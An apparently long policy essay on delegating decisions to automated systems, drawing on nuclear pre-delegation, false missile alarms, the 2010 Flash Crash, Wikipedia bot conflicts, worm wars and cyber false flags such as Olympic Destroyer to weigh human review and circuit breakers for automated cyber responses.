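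Automation bias is the habit of deferring to a machine's advice, and professionals have it too. In the 1990s, Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues gave airline pilots in a flight simulator a false automated warning of an engine fire. The pilots shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed nothing wrong, and many later remembered confirming signs that had never appeared. An analyst who approves a counterstrike on a false alarm might also sincerely believe they had checked it.

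Experience with AI may make people less prone to automation bias. In an experiment published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft and let them change their answers after advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* likewise predicts that automation bias will become less likely as people gain experience. But an analyst who knows that software makes mistakes still has to work out whether it has made one in a particular case.

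A reviewer also has to be quite good for the review to be worthwhile. In the invented network described earlier, software flags nine real attacks and 100 harmless events a day. Suppose each flag proposes isolating a server, and that a correct isolation saves $400,000 while a mistaken one costs $100,000. Approving every proposal would save $3.6 million a day and cost $10 million. Even a reviewer who never turned down a real attack would have to reject more than 64 of the 100 false alarms to do better than never isolating a server. By comparison, Holbrook's participants held out against the robot about a third of the time.

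A person with only a few seconds to decide probably adds little judgement, unless they know something the software doesn't, such as that the payroll system is moving tonight. The Soviet officer who disbelieved a missile warning in 1983 had minutes, and his own reason to doubt it. Requiring a person's approval may still be useful for slowing the system down, since nobody can approve a thousand actions a minute. It also gives a government someone to blame, though that is less useful. For action against a foreign system, where waiting usually does little harm, it is better to give the reviewer an hour and a telephone.

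None of these experiments measures how much time a person needs to judge a machine's recommendation, though it would be fairly easy to find out. Researchers could give working security analysts a mixture of sound and unsound recommendations to disable a foreign server, allowing five seconds for some, five minutes for others and an hour for the rest, and compare how often the analysts rejected each kind at each time limit. If analysts given five seconds rejected sound and unsound recommendations equally often, their approval would be a formality, and an army that relied on it would in effect have delegated the decision to the machine.

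## What nuclear pre-delegation shows

In the 1950s, a nuclear attack could have reached the United States before the president had time to decide how to respond, so the government authorized military commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons. Historians can now read many of those orders. No commander ever used the authority, so the history shows how governments delegate and what they fear, but not how often a commander acting alone would have made a mistake.

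### Eisenhower's instructions

American planners feared that a Soviet surprise attack would kill the president and leave nobody able to give the bombers their orders. General Curtis LeMay, who commanded the bomber force as head of Strategic Air Command, made this argument in 1950. Feaver and Geers (2017), in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, quote a later Pentagon study, which found that the president could command his forces until the attack killed him or try to escape, "but not both".

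President Eisenhower delegated in stages. In 1956 he let air defence units use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957, and in late 1959 he approved instructions for the heads of Strategic Air Command and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. This chronology comes from the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). How much a commander could do alone depended on what he would be attacking and where:

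| Situation | What the commander could attack | Did he have to try to reach the president? |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines about to attack the United States | Those bombers or submarines, in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas | No |
| A major Soviet attack on American forces abroad | The attacking forces, but not Soviet territory | Yes |
| A Soviet nuclear attack on the United States | Soviet territory | Yes |

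The attack in the second row did not have to be nuclear. If Soviet tanks had overwhelmed American troops in West Germany and the president could not be reached, the commander in Europe could have used nuclear weapons first. His authority would have lapsed once he could talk to the president again.

According to Burr (2001), who edited the released documents, Eisenhower rewrote drafts himself because he worried that a commander might assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought that delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", and he did not want senior commanders to pass the power down without his approval. At least one may have done so anyway. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific for the Pentagon, later wrote that Admiral Harry Felt had given authority to his subordinates because his headquarters in Hawaii regularly lost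 contact with Washington.

Later presidents kept the arrangement despite doubts about it. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, a White House aide, warned President Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might start a nuclear war. Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin and Cuban crises. Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest", because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. In March 1964 McNamara nevertheless recommended that President Johnson approve much the same instructions, and Johnson did.

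By October 1968 the plans provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two countries, and answering a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. The government reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the delegations in 1976. It has not disclosed whether any remain.

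The public learned about this slowly. A historian mentioned the instructions in print in 1983, and the National Security Archive requested them in 1993. It obtained censored documents in 1998 and the instructions themselves in 2001, after an appeals panel overruled the agencies that wanted to keep them secret. Parts are still classified, apparently because the Defense Department argued that they related to current war plans.

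### Always and never

Feaver, a political scientist, calls the underlying problem the always/never dilemma. Nuclear weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even after a surprise attack, and must never go off by accident or without authority. Measures that serve one aim often harm the other. A lock that needs a code from Washington keeps a rogue officer from using a bomb, but it makes the bomb useless if Washington has been destroyed.

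Pre-delegation makes it more likely that nuclear weapons can always be used when needed, but less likely that they will never be used without authorisation. A commander who may have to act after losing all contact with the president must already hold everything he needs to give a valid order. He could therefore give an unauthorised order that looked genuine to everyone below him. Feaver and Geers add a third aim, civilian control, which pre-delegation usually weakens too. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw the Soviets massing planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off, although the published instructions don't allow that.

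The alternatives to pre-delegation were also bad. The legal line of succession runs through the vice president and congressional leaders, few of whom would have been ready to manage a nuclear war. Passing command automatically down the military hierarchy risked creating several acting presidents at once, as officials lost contact and regained it. Written permission was easier to arrange and had a clearer legal basis, and a surviving president could take control back.

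### Perimeter

The Soviet Union dealt with the same fear by building Perimeter, a system that used rockets to carry launch orders if other communications had failed. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described how it worked after interviewing Russians who had designed and operated it:

1. In a crisis, the General Staff, the top military command, activates a radio bunker near Moscow by sending it part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
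2. Equipment there checks for nuclear explosions nearby and for a loss of contact with the General Staff.
3. If it detects both, it composes a launch order and transmits it to special rockets hundreds of miles away.
4. Those rockets fly over the missile fields for about half an hour, broadcasting the order.
5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their crews.

American intelligence watched a test of the later steps on 13 November 1984. Experts disagree about who or what makes the decision in step 3. Blair said that a small team carried out mechanical procedures and that everything else was automatic. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, has said that Perimeter was only a communication system with no automatic response. His *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) includes part of a 1985 document in which a senior Communist Party official complained that a proposal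 for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. The complaint would make little sense if the Soviet Union already had such a system.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, is more cautious, saying that nobody outside knows how much freedom the bunker's operators had, but that Soviet documents show the system never ran in a fully automatic mode. The evidence seems to favour the account with a person in the bunker, though it is less clear what that person would have added. A junior officer who had felt the explosions and could not reach Moscow would have had few reasons to refuse, so the difference between the two accounts may matter less in practice.

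Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time to think. Valery Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, whose comments to Wired appear in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*, said its purpose was to restrain their own side. A leader who knew retaliation was guaranteed would not have to launch on an uncertain warning. A standing ability to respond can therefore slow a decision, if it can survive an attack and is used only once an attack is confirmed.

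### Two false alarms

A missile fired from the United States reaches Russia in under thirty minutes. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite reported such a launch, and within minutes it reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite command centre, had his crew check the equipment, and they found no fault. He still reported the alarm to his superiors as false. Sunlight reflected from clouds had triggered it.

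Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought an American attack would begin with many missiles, since five could not cripple the Soviet Union. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. His crew could not see a launch in the satellite's pictures. He also told RFE/RL that he "had a funny feeling in my gut".

Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, but Podvig thinks the danger has been "somewhat exaggerated". The alarm probably went up the chain to the General Staff automatically, and other officers would probably have recognised it as false. At most, they could have obtained a preliminary command from the leadership, which made it possible to transmit a launch order but did not launch anything. Soviet procedure was then to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Petrov judged well, but the system did not depend on one officer's judgement.

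The American alarm of 9 November 1979 was more convincing. Screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian warning command, showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, explains that the pattern matched an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles. Petrov's main reason for doubt would not have applied. The computers were displaying a drill as if it were real, and officers rejected the warning because the satellites and radars had detected no launches.

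A story told by Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, shows how little time a president might have to respond to a nuclear attack. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, woke at 3 a.m. to a call from his assistant, William Odom, who reported 250 incoming missiles, then 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom rang again to say that other sensors showed nothing. Most accounts date the call to November 1979, including Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012). But it may have come during another false alarm, on 3 June 1980, since Odom is known to have listened to that night's warning conference.

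American forces reacted to false warnings of attack while officers were still checking them. In November 1979 the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. When a faulty computer repeated its June 1980 warning three days later, some bomber crews started their engines. The crews could do this before anyone believed the warning because they could turn the engines off again.

People also disbelieved the machines when they had no other sensor to consult. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Podvig reports that only one obeyed and the rest recognised a mistake. If the same program had been running every centre, they would probably have all obeyed or all refused.

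### Where the comparison with cyber fails

Feaver and Geers wrote their account to test whether cyber commanders should receive similar authority. They found that cyberattacks resemble nuclear attacks in their speed, their surprise and their reliance on specialists whose work politicians do not understand. But they thought the damage from cyberattacks was too small to create an always/never dilemma. If a cyber weapon fails when a president wants it, the country survives, so there is less reason to accept the risks of delegation. They expected cyber commanders to have more trouble than nuclear commanders in persuading political leaders to delegate, but a year later Trump signed NSPM-13.

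A cyberattack is also unlikely to disarm its victim. Nuclear pre-delegation made sense because a first strike might destroy the bombers and kill the only person allowed to launch them. A state that loses its power grid still has its army, and usually most of its hackers. Feaver and Geers suggest, for example, that Iran may have waited two years to retaliate for Stuxnet. The nearest cyber equivalent to losing the bombers is losing secret access to an enemy's networks, which would be damaging but would not leave a country defenceless.

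A missile launch is easier to attribute than a cyberattack. Feaver and Geers would therefore let commanders block an attack without knowing who was behind it, but require firm attribution before any significant retaliation. They would also allow a narrow counterstrike against the attacking computer if nothing else could stop serious harm, preferably one that stopped only the hostile program. This counterstrike goes further than the own-network rule would allow.

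Petrov's reasoning would not work well on cyber alerts. A warning of five missiles looked false because both sides expected a nuclear attack to be much larger, whereas a real cyberattack can look like one odd login. Every warning of a nuclear attack on either country has also been false so far, so an officer could have dismissed them all and been right, but an analyst who dismissed every cyber alert would miss real intrusions every week.

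A rule for blocking traffic applies every day, so its designers can count its mistakes and correct it. Nobody could learn from experience whether Eisenhower's conditions were well drafted, because no commander ever applied them. A rule for striking foreign systems would probably also apply too rarely for its designers to learn from its mistakes, so in this respect it is closer to the nuclear case.

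### What carries over

Delegated authority tends to spread when officials fear responding too late. Nuclear pre-delegation covered air defence units in 1956 and extended to senior commanders in 1959, and by 1968 the plans covered two enemies at once. Teams in Schneider and colleagues' war game expanded delegation in much the same way within an afternoon. Officials who doubted the nuclear policy renewed it, perhaps because nobody wanted to be the one who left the country unable to respond. A cyber delegation would be easier to withdraw if it expired on a fixed date.

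Eisenhower graded authority by where the weapon would explode, giving commanders the most freedom over the high seas and in the upper atmosphere and the least over Soviet territory. This approach is worth copying, and the own-network rule applies it to software. Eisenhower's limits might not have held in a war, because the main American war plan from 1960 called for a massive opening attack and the Soviet Union might not have cooperated in keeping the fighting small.

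Secret delegation cannot deter anyone who doesn't know about it. In September 1964, after the Republican candidate Barry Goldwater spoke about pre-delegation, Johnson publicly denied that commanders had any such authority, and he did not correct the denial when Bundy advised him to make a statement. Unless Soviet spies had learned of the delegation, Moscow could have thought that killing the president would prevent retaliation. The official who complained in 1985 about the neglected automatic system had seen this problem, as the proposal included "a notification to the adversary".

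Publishing everything would help an enemy find a way around the plan. Britain's compromise is a handwritten letter from the prime minister, locked in a safe on each missile submarine, with orders for use after a nuclear attack. The public knows that the letters exist but not what is in them. The same is true of NSPM-13, but operators may use the cyber authority it grants in any week, whereas the letters apply only after a nuclear attack.

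## Runaway interactions between automated programs

No commander ever used Eisenhower's nuclear instructions, so they provide no evidence of what happens when two sides both act on standing orders. Commercial software provides some, because programs with fixed instructions have been reacting to one another in shops, stock markets and an online encyclopaedia for about two decades. Most of the programs' owners meant each other no harm, so these cases are an imperfect guide to how the programs of hostile states would interact.

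### The $23.7 million book

In April 2011 Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, looked on Amazon for *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print genetics book. Used copies started at $35.54. Two sellers offered new copies, at $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*.

Amazon lets independent sellers set prices with software that takes account of competitors' prices. Eisen watched two such sellers, profnath and bordeebook, for ten days and worked out their rules, which Druett (2011) quotes. Once a day profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Each round therefore multiplied both prices by about 1.268, doubling them roughly every three days. Ten rounds from $2,198,177.95 comes to $23.7 million, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on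 18 April.

Each rule made sense on its own. Profnath presumably wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and meant to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered the book, so it needed a margin. A markup of 27 per cent is ordinary in retail. But with profnath's rule, any markup above 0.17 per cent would have raised the loop gain above one.

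If the new copies had started near the price of the used ones, the climb would have taken about 56 rounds, or eight weeks, and neither owner intervened in that time. They had little reason to check, since a seller who sets an absurd price loses only a sale. The climb ended when profnath noticed, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011). A maximum price in either program would have stopped it much earlier. Cutting the price without changing a rule would only have restarted the climb from a lower price.

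### The Flash Crash

Feedback between automated programs can raise a book's price for weeks without hurting anyone if nobody buys the book. On 6 May 2010, similar feedback hit the American stock market, where millions of people had money invested.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010 started when a fund manager decided to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-Mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Officials identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a firm in Kansas, according to a New York Times summary reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). The main account of what followed is *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, a staff report by the two American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

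| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini's price falls about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | It falls another 1.7 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| 3:00 | Most share prices are back to sensible levels |

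The regulators paid most attention to how the program set its pace. It aimed to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts traded across the market in the previous minute, regardless of price or time, and it finished in twenty minutes. On an earlier occasion, the same firm had needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of manual orders and programs that took account of price.

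High-frequency traders use computers to buy and sell within fractions of a second, and they never hold much for long. They bought many of the first contracts, then began to sell once they held about 3,300. They found few other buyers, so they repeatedly sold the same contracts to each other. The extra trades raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In the worst fourteen seconds, they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with.

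The program sold 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, so this feedback would sustain itself if each contract it sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the market. The high-frequency traders were trading about 135 contracts for each one they kept in those fourteen seconds, so the feedback could have sustained itself for a short time, although the published figures aren't enough to prove it. Anyone designing a cyber defence that responds more strongly as alerts increase would need to make sure that its own activity didn't generate alerts.

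Orders to buy E-Minis fell from almost $6 billion that morning to about $58 million by 2:45. In the last half second before the pause, sales of only 1,100 contracts lowered the price by more than 1 per cent.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the E-Mini trades, had software called Stop Logic that paused trading for five seconds to prevent a cascade of falling prices. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says participants could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. Five seconds is too short for anyone to work out what is happening, so the pause probably worked by giving buyers' orders time to arrive. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts in the thirteen minutes before the pause. It kept running and sold the other 40,000 in the six minutes after the pause, more than twice as fast, while the price rose.

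### When everyone stops at once

Automatic pauses worsened a separate crisis in individual shares. Many trading firms had built halts into their own systems so that staff could check conditions before trading resumed. As the E-Mini fell, these halts triggered at about the same time, and staff had to decide whether the prices were real or the data was faulty. Some told the CFTC and SEC that they feared a "cataclysmic event" they hadn't yet heard about. A significant number of firms withdrew from the market, and those that went back to trading by hand couldn't keep up.

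Each firm's caution was reasonable, but the firms that stopped trading were the ones that normally stood ready to buy. Ordinary investors had left stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a price falls far enough. These orders now triggered when there were almost no buyers. Some matched with stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that nobody expects to be used. Traders post them to satisfy a rule that they must always offer a price. Some shares sold for $100,000 and others for a penny, so an order meant to limit an investor's losses could have sold his shares for almost nothing.

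A state that halted its own counterattacks would not cause this problem, because there would be one less attacker in the exchange. Halting its automatic blocking would be more like what the trading firms did, because it would remove protection when people most needed it. A halt should therefore apply to action against foreign systems but not to automatic blocking.

The people at the trading firms had a pause, which is what advocates of human control ask for. During that pause, some of them imagined a catastrophe. Officials who stopped an exchange of cyberattacks to find out what was happening might do the same, and they would have much less data.

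### Disputes over the cause

CME Group objected to the attention on the fund. It said the fund's orders made up 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini trading and under 5 per cent of sales during the steepest three and a half minutes, and that more than half of them were executed while the market was rising. CME Group had an interest in defending its market and a customer's use of it, but its last point agrees with the regulators' numbers.

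The two sides were partly measuring different things. The fund's share of all sales looks small because high-frequency traders were repeatedly reselling the same contracts, which raised the total. The regulators also counted net sales, which exclude this reselling. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors selling to reduce their holdings sold 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers wanted. The fund's program sold about 35,000, more than the entire excess. That makes it a substantial cause of the fall, though others could have sold less or bought more.

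Nanex, a market-data company, blamed high-frequency traders who reached their limits and dumped their contracts at 2:42:44, according to NexusFi, a website for traders. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wrote that there was "no one culprit", and in *Crash Cart* (2010) he also blamed nervous markets and the links between them. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the next year to fraud and to placing deceptive orders, but his plea did not settle how much his orders had mattered on 6 May.

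The regulators could demand records from every firm involved but still needed almost five months to publish their findings. Nobody could order two hostile governments to hand over their logs. If an exchange of cyberattacks ended after four minutes, both governments would probably have to decide what to do next before they knew what had caused it.

### Crashes too fast to see

Smaller crashes happen much faster and far more often. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for extreme moves lasting less than 1.5 seconds (*Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, 2012, a preprint of a paper published in 2013). They counted a move if the price changed at least ten times in a row in the same direction and by more than 0.8 per cent overall. They found 18,520 such moves, more than ten per trading day across the market, including one crash that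 lasted 25 thousandths of a second.

Johnson and colleagues chose the time limit with human reactions in mind. A chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and most people need about a second to notice a danger and act. For events longer than a second, the sizes of the price moves followed the power law usual for markets over longer periods. When shorter events were included, the sizes stopped following it, starting at about 650 milliseconds for crashes and about 950 milliseconds for spikes.

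They explain this as crowding, in which many programs use the same strategy. In their model, a program decides what to do by looking at whether each of the last m price changes was up or down, which allows 2^(m+1) distinct strategies. A fast program has no time to look far back, so m is small. If m is 3, 100 programs share 16 strategies, about six to each, and groups of them buy or sell together without anyone having planned it. If m is 9, there are 1,024 strategies and little crowding.

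Cyber defence may be prone to the same crowding, since many organisations buy the same few products. But the explanation for the market events is less certain than the count. Johnson and colleagues had no data on who made each trade, so they inferred from the speed and the change in the pattern that machines were acting alone. They acknowledge that other explanations may fit. In *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025) compared similar events in different years and concluded that liquidity, or how easily traders can find someone to trade with, plays the dominant role in how they arise. That fits the fall of the E-Mini, whose price dropped fastest when hardly any buyers were left.

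Many of the tiny crashes also reversed almost immediately. In the model, prices can rebound without any exchange rule. In a real market, a price that is obviously too low attracts buyers, but no one profits in the same way from restoring a hospital's wiped records.

### Wikipedia's bots

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, approved programs that fix links, correct spelling and remove vandalism. Sometimes one bot undoes another's edit, which is called a revert. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues counted reverts in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. On the English edition, the average bot reverted other bots 105 times over the decade, while the average human reverted other humans 3 times. A bot typically took about a month to revert another bot in return, and some pairs continued for years. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that even bots designed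 to be helpful could conflict because nobody coordinated their owners.

In *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, Geiger and Halfaker (2017) examined why bots reverted each other's edits and concluded that the overwhelming majority of these supposed conflicts were routine and productive work. In one example, people who disagreed about the spaces around a dash renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot updated the pages that redirected to it. Seven months later somebody changed the name back, and another bot running the same code updated the redirects again. The second bot's edits restored the earlier version exactly, so an automated count includes them as reverts, although both bots were working as intended.

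A few of the fights were real. In July 2016 a bug made a program called CyberBot II delete parts of footnotes that it should have repaired. Another program, AnomieBOT, put them back, and CyberBot II deleted them again. They reverted each other 396 times, including 41 times in four days on an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic. CyberBot II labelled its deletions "Rescuing 1 sources", the message its developer had set for repairs. Two states that agreed to attach explanatory labels to their automatic actions could have the same problem, because the labels would describe what the designers intended, which may not be what the software did.

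Another pair of bots reverted each other's link formatting only 41 times in two and a half years, because one of them ran every month or two. The slower program would also limit the speed of a cyber exchange.

None of these fights could get much worse, because a revert only restores the previous version and the gain can't exceed one. Wikipedia also requires most bots to wait ten seconds between edits. Every edit is public, and any of about 1,250 administrators on the English edition can block a malfunctioning bot. The developer of CyberBot II quickly switched it off when people complained. In Boboila and colleagues' experiment, the language model broke a similar cycle without anyone's help.

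Geiger and Halfaker's objection applies to cyber conflict too. Suppose a ministry reinstalls clean software on its computers every night, and a foreign spy agency's program reinstalls itself every morning. A log would show the two sides undoing each other's work for months. The agency might conclude that the ministry had found its program and was fighting back, when the ministry didn't know the program was there.

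### Worms against worms

A program can also do more damage than the one it was written to remove. The Blaster worm began spreading between Windows computers on 11 August 2003. Within days someone released Welchia, which got in through the same flaw, deleted Blaster if it found it, and tried to download Microsoft's patch for the flaw. It then searched for more computers to infect.

Every machine that Welchia "repaired" began sending out large numbers of messages to find other machines, and this traffic overwhelmed networks that Blaster might have left working. The worm congested the US Navy and Marine Corps intranet, and the State Department had to shut down part of its network for several hours. Welchia's makers had programmed it to delete itself eventually, but this did not prevent the congestion.

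The Welchia worm grew out of control without another program responding to it. An ordinary exchange between programs escalates only if each side responds to the other, but a worm spreads by copying itself. Limiting the number of replies would therefore not contain a worm. Its makers would also have to limit how many machines it could reach, which is hard because it runs on computers they don't control.

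The worm families of 2004 came closer to a hostile exchange. Some versions of Netsky, written by an 18-year-old German named Sven Jaschan, contained insults aimed at the people who wrote two rival worms, Bagle and MyDoom, and removed those worms from infected computers. The worm writers kept releasing new versions, and by June there were about 29 of Netsky and 28 of Bagle. Netsky had first appeared in mid-February, so a new version came out every four or five days on average. That gap was the time people took to write each one. If AI agents could write and release new versions by themselves, it could shrink to hours or less.

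### What a circuit breaker depends on

After the crash of 1987, American markets adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall too far. They did not halt trading on 6 May 2010 because the fall was too small by the measure they used, but about thirty companies in the S&P 500 lost at least 10 per cent within five minutes that day, as Lincoln Daily News noted. The SEC then proposed to pause trading in any share that moved by 10 per cent or more in five minutes, according to WatersTechnology's *NYSE Helps Chop Off Fat-Finger Mistakes*. It later considered a rule that would block trades outside a set range of prices, which would prevent sales at a penny.

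People who fear a flash war often propose a mechanism for states similar to the circuit breakers used in financial markets, but it would lack several things that make those circuit breakers work.

A circuit breaker relies on a number everyone accepts. If a share falls from $40 to $36, the buyer and seller both see a 10 per cent loss. Two governments would not agree how bad an attack on a port was, and both would have reasons to exaggerate. Each could instead count something that needs no agreement, such as how many times its own software had replied. The limit of two replies proposed earlier works this way.

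An exchange also sees all the trades on its own market. CME could halt trading in the E-Mini because it trades only there. Ordinary shares were harder to halt because they traded on some fifty venues, according to the Associated Press. In a cyber conflict between states, the cloud and telecoms companies that carry the traffic would probably see the most. A hosting company might notice two of its customers' servers attacking each other and could cut both off. But it would not see attacks that took another route, and China would be unlikely to accept an American company as referee.

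CME could also halt trading for everyone without asking permission, because traders had accepted its rules in order to use its market. Nobody has that authority over two hostile governments, so each can only halt its own software. That would end a purely automatic exchange, but it would not stop an adversary who is attacking on purpose. A government that couldn't tell whether the attack was deliberate might be unwilling to halt its software.

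Exchanges can undo some of the damage by cancelling trades. According to the SEC, the American exchanges agreed on the evening of 6 May to cancel trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60 per cent away from those before the plunge. They cancelled about 20,000. Someone who sold at half price got nothing back, because that fell short of the threshold. States cannot cancel the wiping of a disk, so they would have to limit their software beforehand to actions it could reverse. Compensation might cover any remaining damage, but a state that paid would be admitting responsibility for an operation it might prefer to deny.

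Circuit breakers sometimes fail. China introduced one for its stock market in January 2016, and it halted trading on two of its first four days, the second time within half an hour of opening. Investors seem to have rushed to sell before the halt could trap them, and the regulator suspended the scheme. A published limit of two cyber replies could have a similar effect if it led operators to use their most powerful tool first. Capping the severity of each reply as well would remove most of the advantage of doing this.

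A pause in a cyber exchange between states would also have to be much longer. Five seconds was enough for E-Minis because other traders were ready to buy and needed only a moment to place orders. In a cyber exchange nobody is waiting to end it, and the officials who could may be asleep. The pause would have to last long enough to wake them, establish which systems had failed, and reach someone on the other side.

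## False flags and forged signals that could set off an automated response

An outsider could start an exchange between two governments' automated systems by making an attack on one look like the other's work. Officials might discover this if they halted their software and telephoned the other side. An operation made to look like someone else's is called a false flag, and forging technical data, such as a source address, is called spoofing. Such deception has misled experienced investigators for weeks or months, and software that responded in seconds would have less evidence than they did.

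### Forged addresses and borrowed machines

Every packet of data carries a source address, which the sending computer fills in and can replace with someone else's. Replies then go to that other address, so forgery is little use for breaking into a computer, which normally requires two-way communication. It works well for flooding a target with junk traffic, because the attacker doesn't need a reply. Many internet providers discard packets whose source addresses can't belong to their own customers, but some don't.

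A forged address can do harm even if the defender's software only blocks traffic. Someone who flooded a hospital with packets bearing its drug supplier's address might cause the software to block the supplier. If the software counterattacked, it would attack the supplier. Snowden described this danger in his example of the Russian hospital, and NDTV reported that he told Wired such a program could start an accidental war.

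Intruders more often work through a computer they have rented or broken into in another country. The source address is then genuine, and traffic can flow both ways. Most intruders only want to hide and don't care which country is blamed, but a hasty defender could still blame the wrong one.

This nearly happened in February 1998, in a case known as Solar Sunrise. Intruders got into at least eleven unclassified American military systems while some 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier were heading for the Persian Gulf because Iraq was obstructing weapons inspectors. The intruders had used Emirnet, a provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq. Officials wondered whether Baghdad was attacking them, according to the National Security Archive (2023). On 25 February, agents searched the homes of two Californian teenagers, who confessed, according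 to an FBI paper in the National Security Archive. An older teenager in Israel had been directing them. The Register's *Solar Sunrise hacker 'Analyzer' escapes jail* called the affair America's first "full-blown infowar false alarm".

The intrusions raised suspicions of Iraq because they came through one foreign provider as war approached, though nobody had forged a link to Iraq. A program that struck back at the previous machine in the chain might have hit a bystander. According to papers published by the National Security Archive, one civilian saved their computer's logs for Air Force investigators after learning that somebody had used it to break into military systems. A program that traced the intrusions further back might have disabled the foreign provider, Emirnet, in a country friendly to the United States.

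Either strike would also have damaged the investigation. Harvard, whose computers the intruders had touched, handed over its system records on 13 February, and the search warrant relied partly on intercepted traffic. If software had disabled the intermediate machines, the traffic would have stopped before anyone traced it to California.

### Copied traits and stolen tools

Investigators also identify hackers by their habits, such as the code they reuse and the tools they prefer. Security companies publish reports on these habits so that other defenders can recognise them, but forgers can use the same reports to imitate them.

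On 8 April 2015, hackers posing as Islamic State supporters under the name CyberCaliphate took the French television network TV5Monde's channels off the air and put the message "Je Suis IS" on its website. The next day, the headline *Islamic State hacks French TV station's broadcasts, websites* (2015) repeated the claim as fact. The network's head later said the station had been a couple of hours from being lost for good, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *TVMonde Attack Linked to Russian Hackers, Not ISIS*. By June the Paris prosecutor's office was "focusing on the Russian angle", The Washington Times (2015) reported, and Russia denied involvement. The French Foreign Ministry's *Attribution of cyber attacks on France to the Russian military intelligence service* (2025) made the accusation official ten years after the attack.

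An automatic response that relied on the signature would have attacked Islamic State's accounts and servers, many of them probably rented from ordinary companies. France was already bombing the group in Iraq, so the mistake might never have been discovered. People learn that they have hit the wrong target partly because the target complains, and France would have been unlikely to take a complaint from an existing enemy seriously.

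The forgery in Olympic Destroyer was much better. On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, this malware shut down Wi-Fi and display screens and stopped the ski lifts at a resort. *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry*, published on Securelist, the research blog of the Russian security company Kaspersky, recounts that within days security companies had found similarities to the work of Chinese hackers, to that of the North Korean Lazarus Group and to earlier malware linked to Russia. On 13 February, Kaspersky found what looked like the best clue. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a hidden record of those tools. The record in the component that wiped files exactly matched Lazarus malware and nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

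Kaspersky's analysts then compared the record with the program it was attached to. Securelist explained that the record listed a 1990s version of the tools, but the program contained code that only the 2010 version produces. Somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus file. Apparently by mistake, the attackers left a genuine record in a version of the program that they built in a hurry after the attack had begun. The analysts had been suspicious from the start, partly because it seemed odd for North Korea to attack while Kim Jong Un's sister was attending the ceremony. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) announced the forgery on 8 March.

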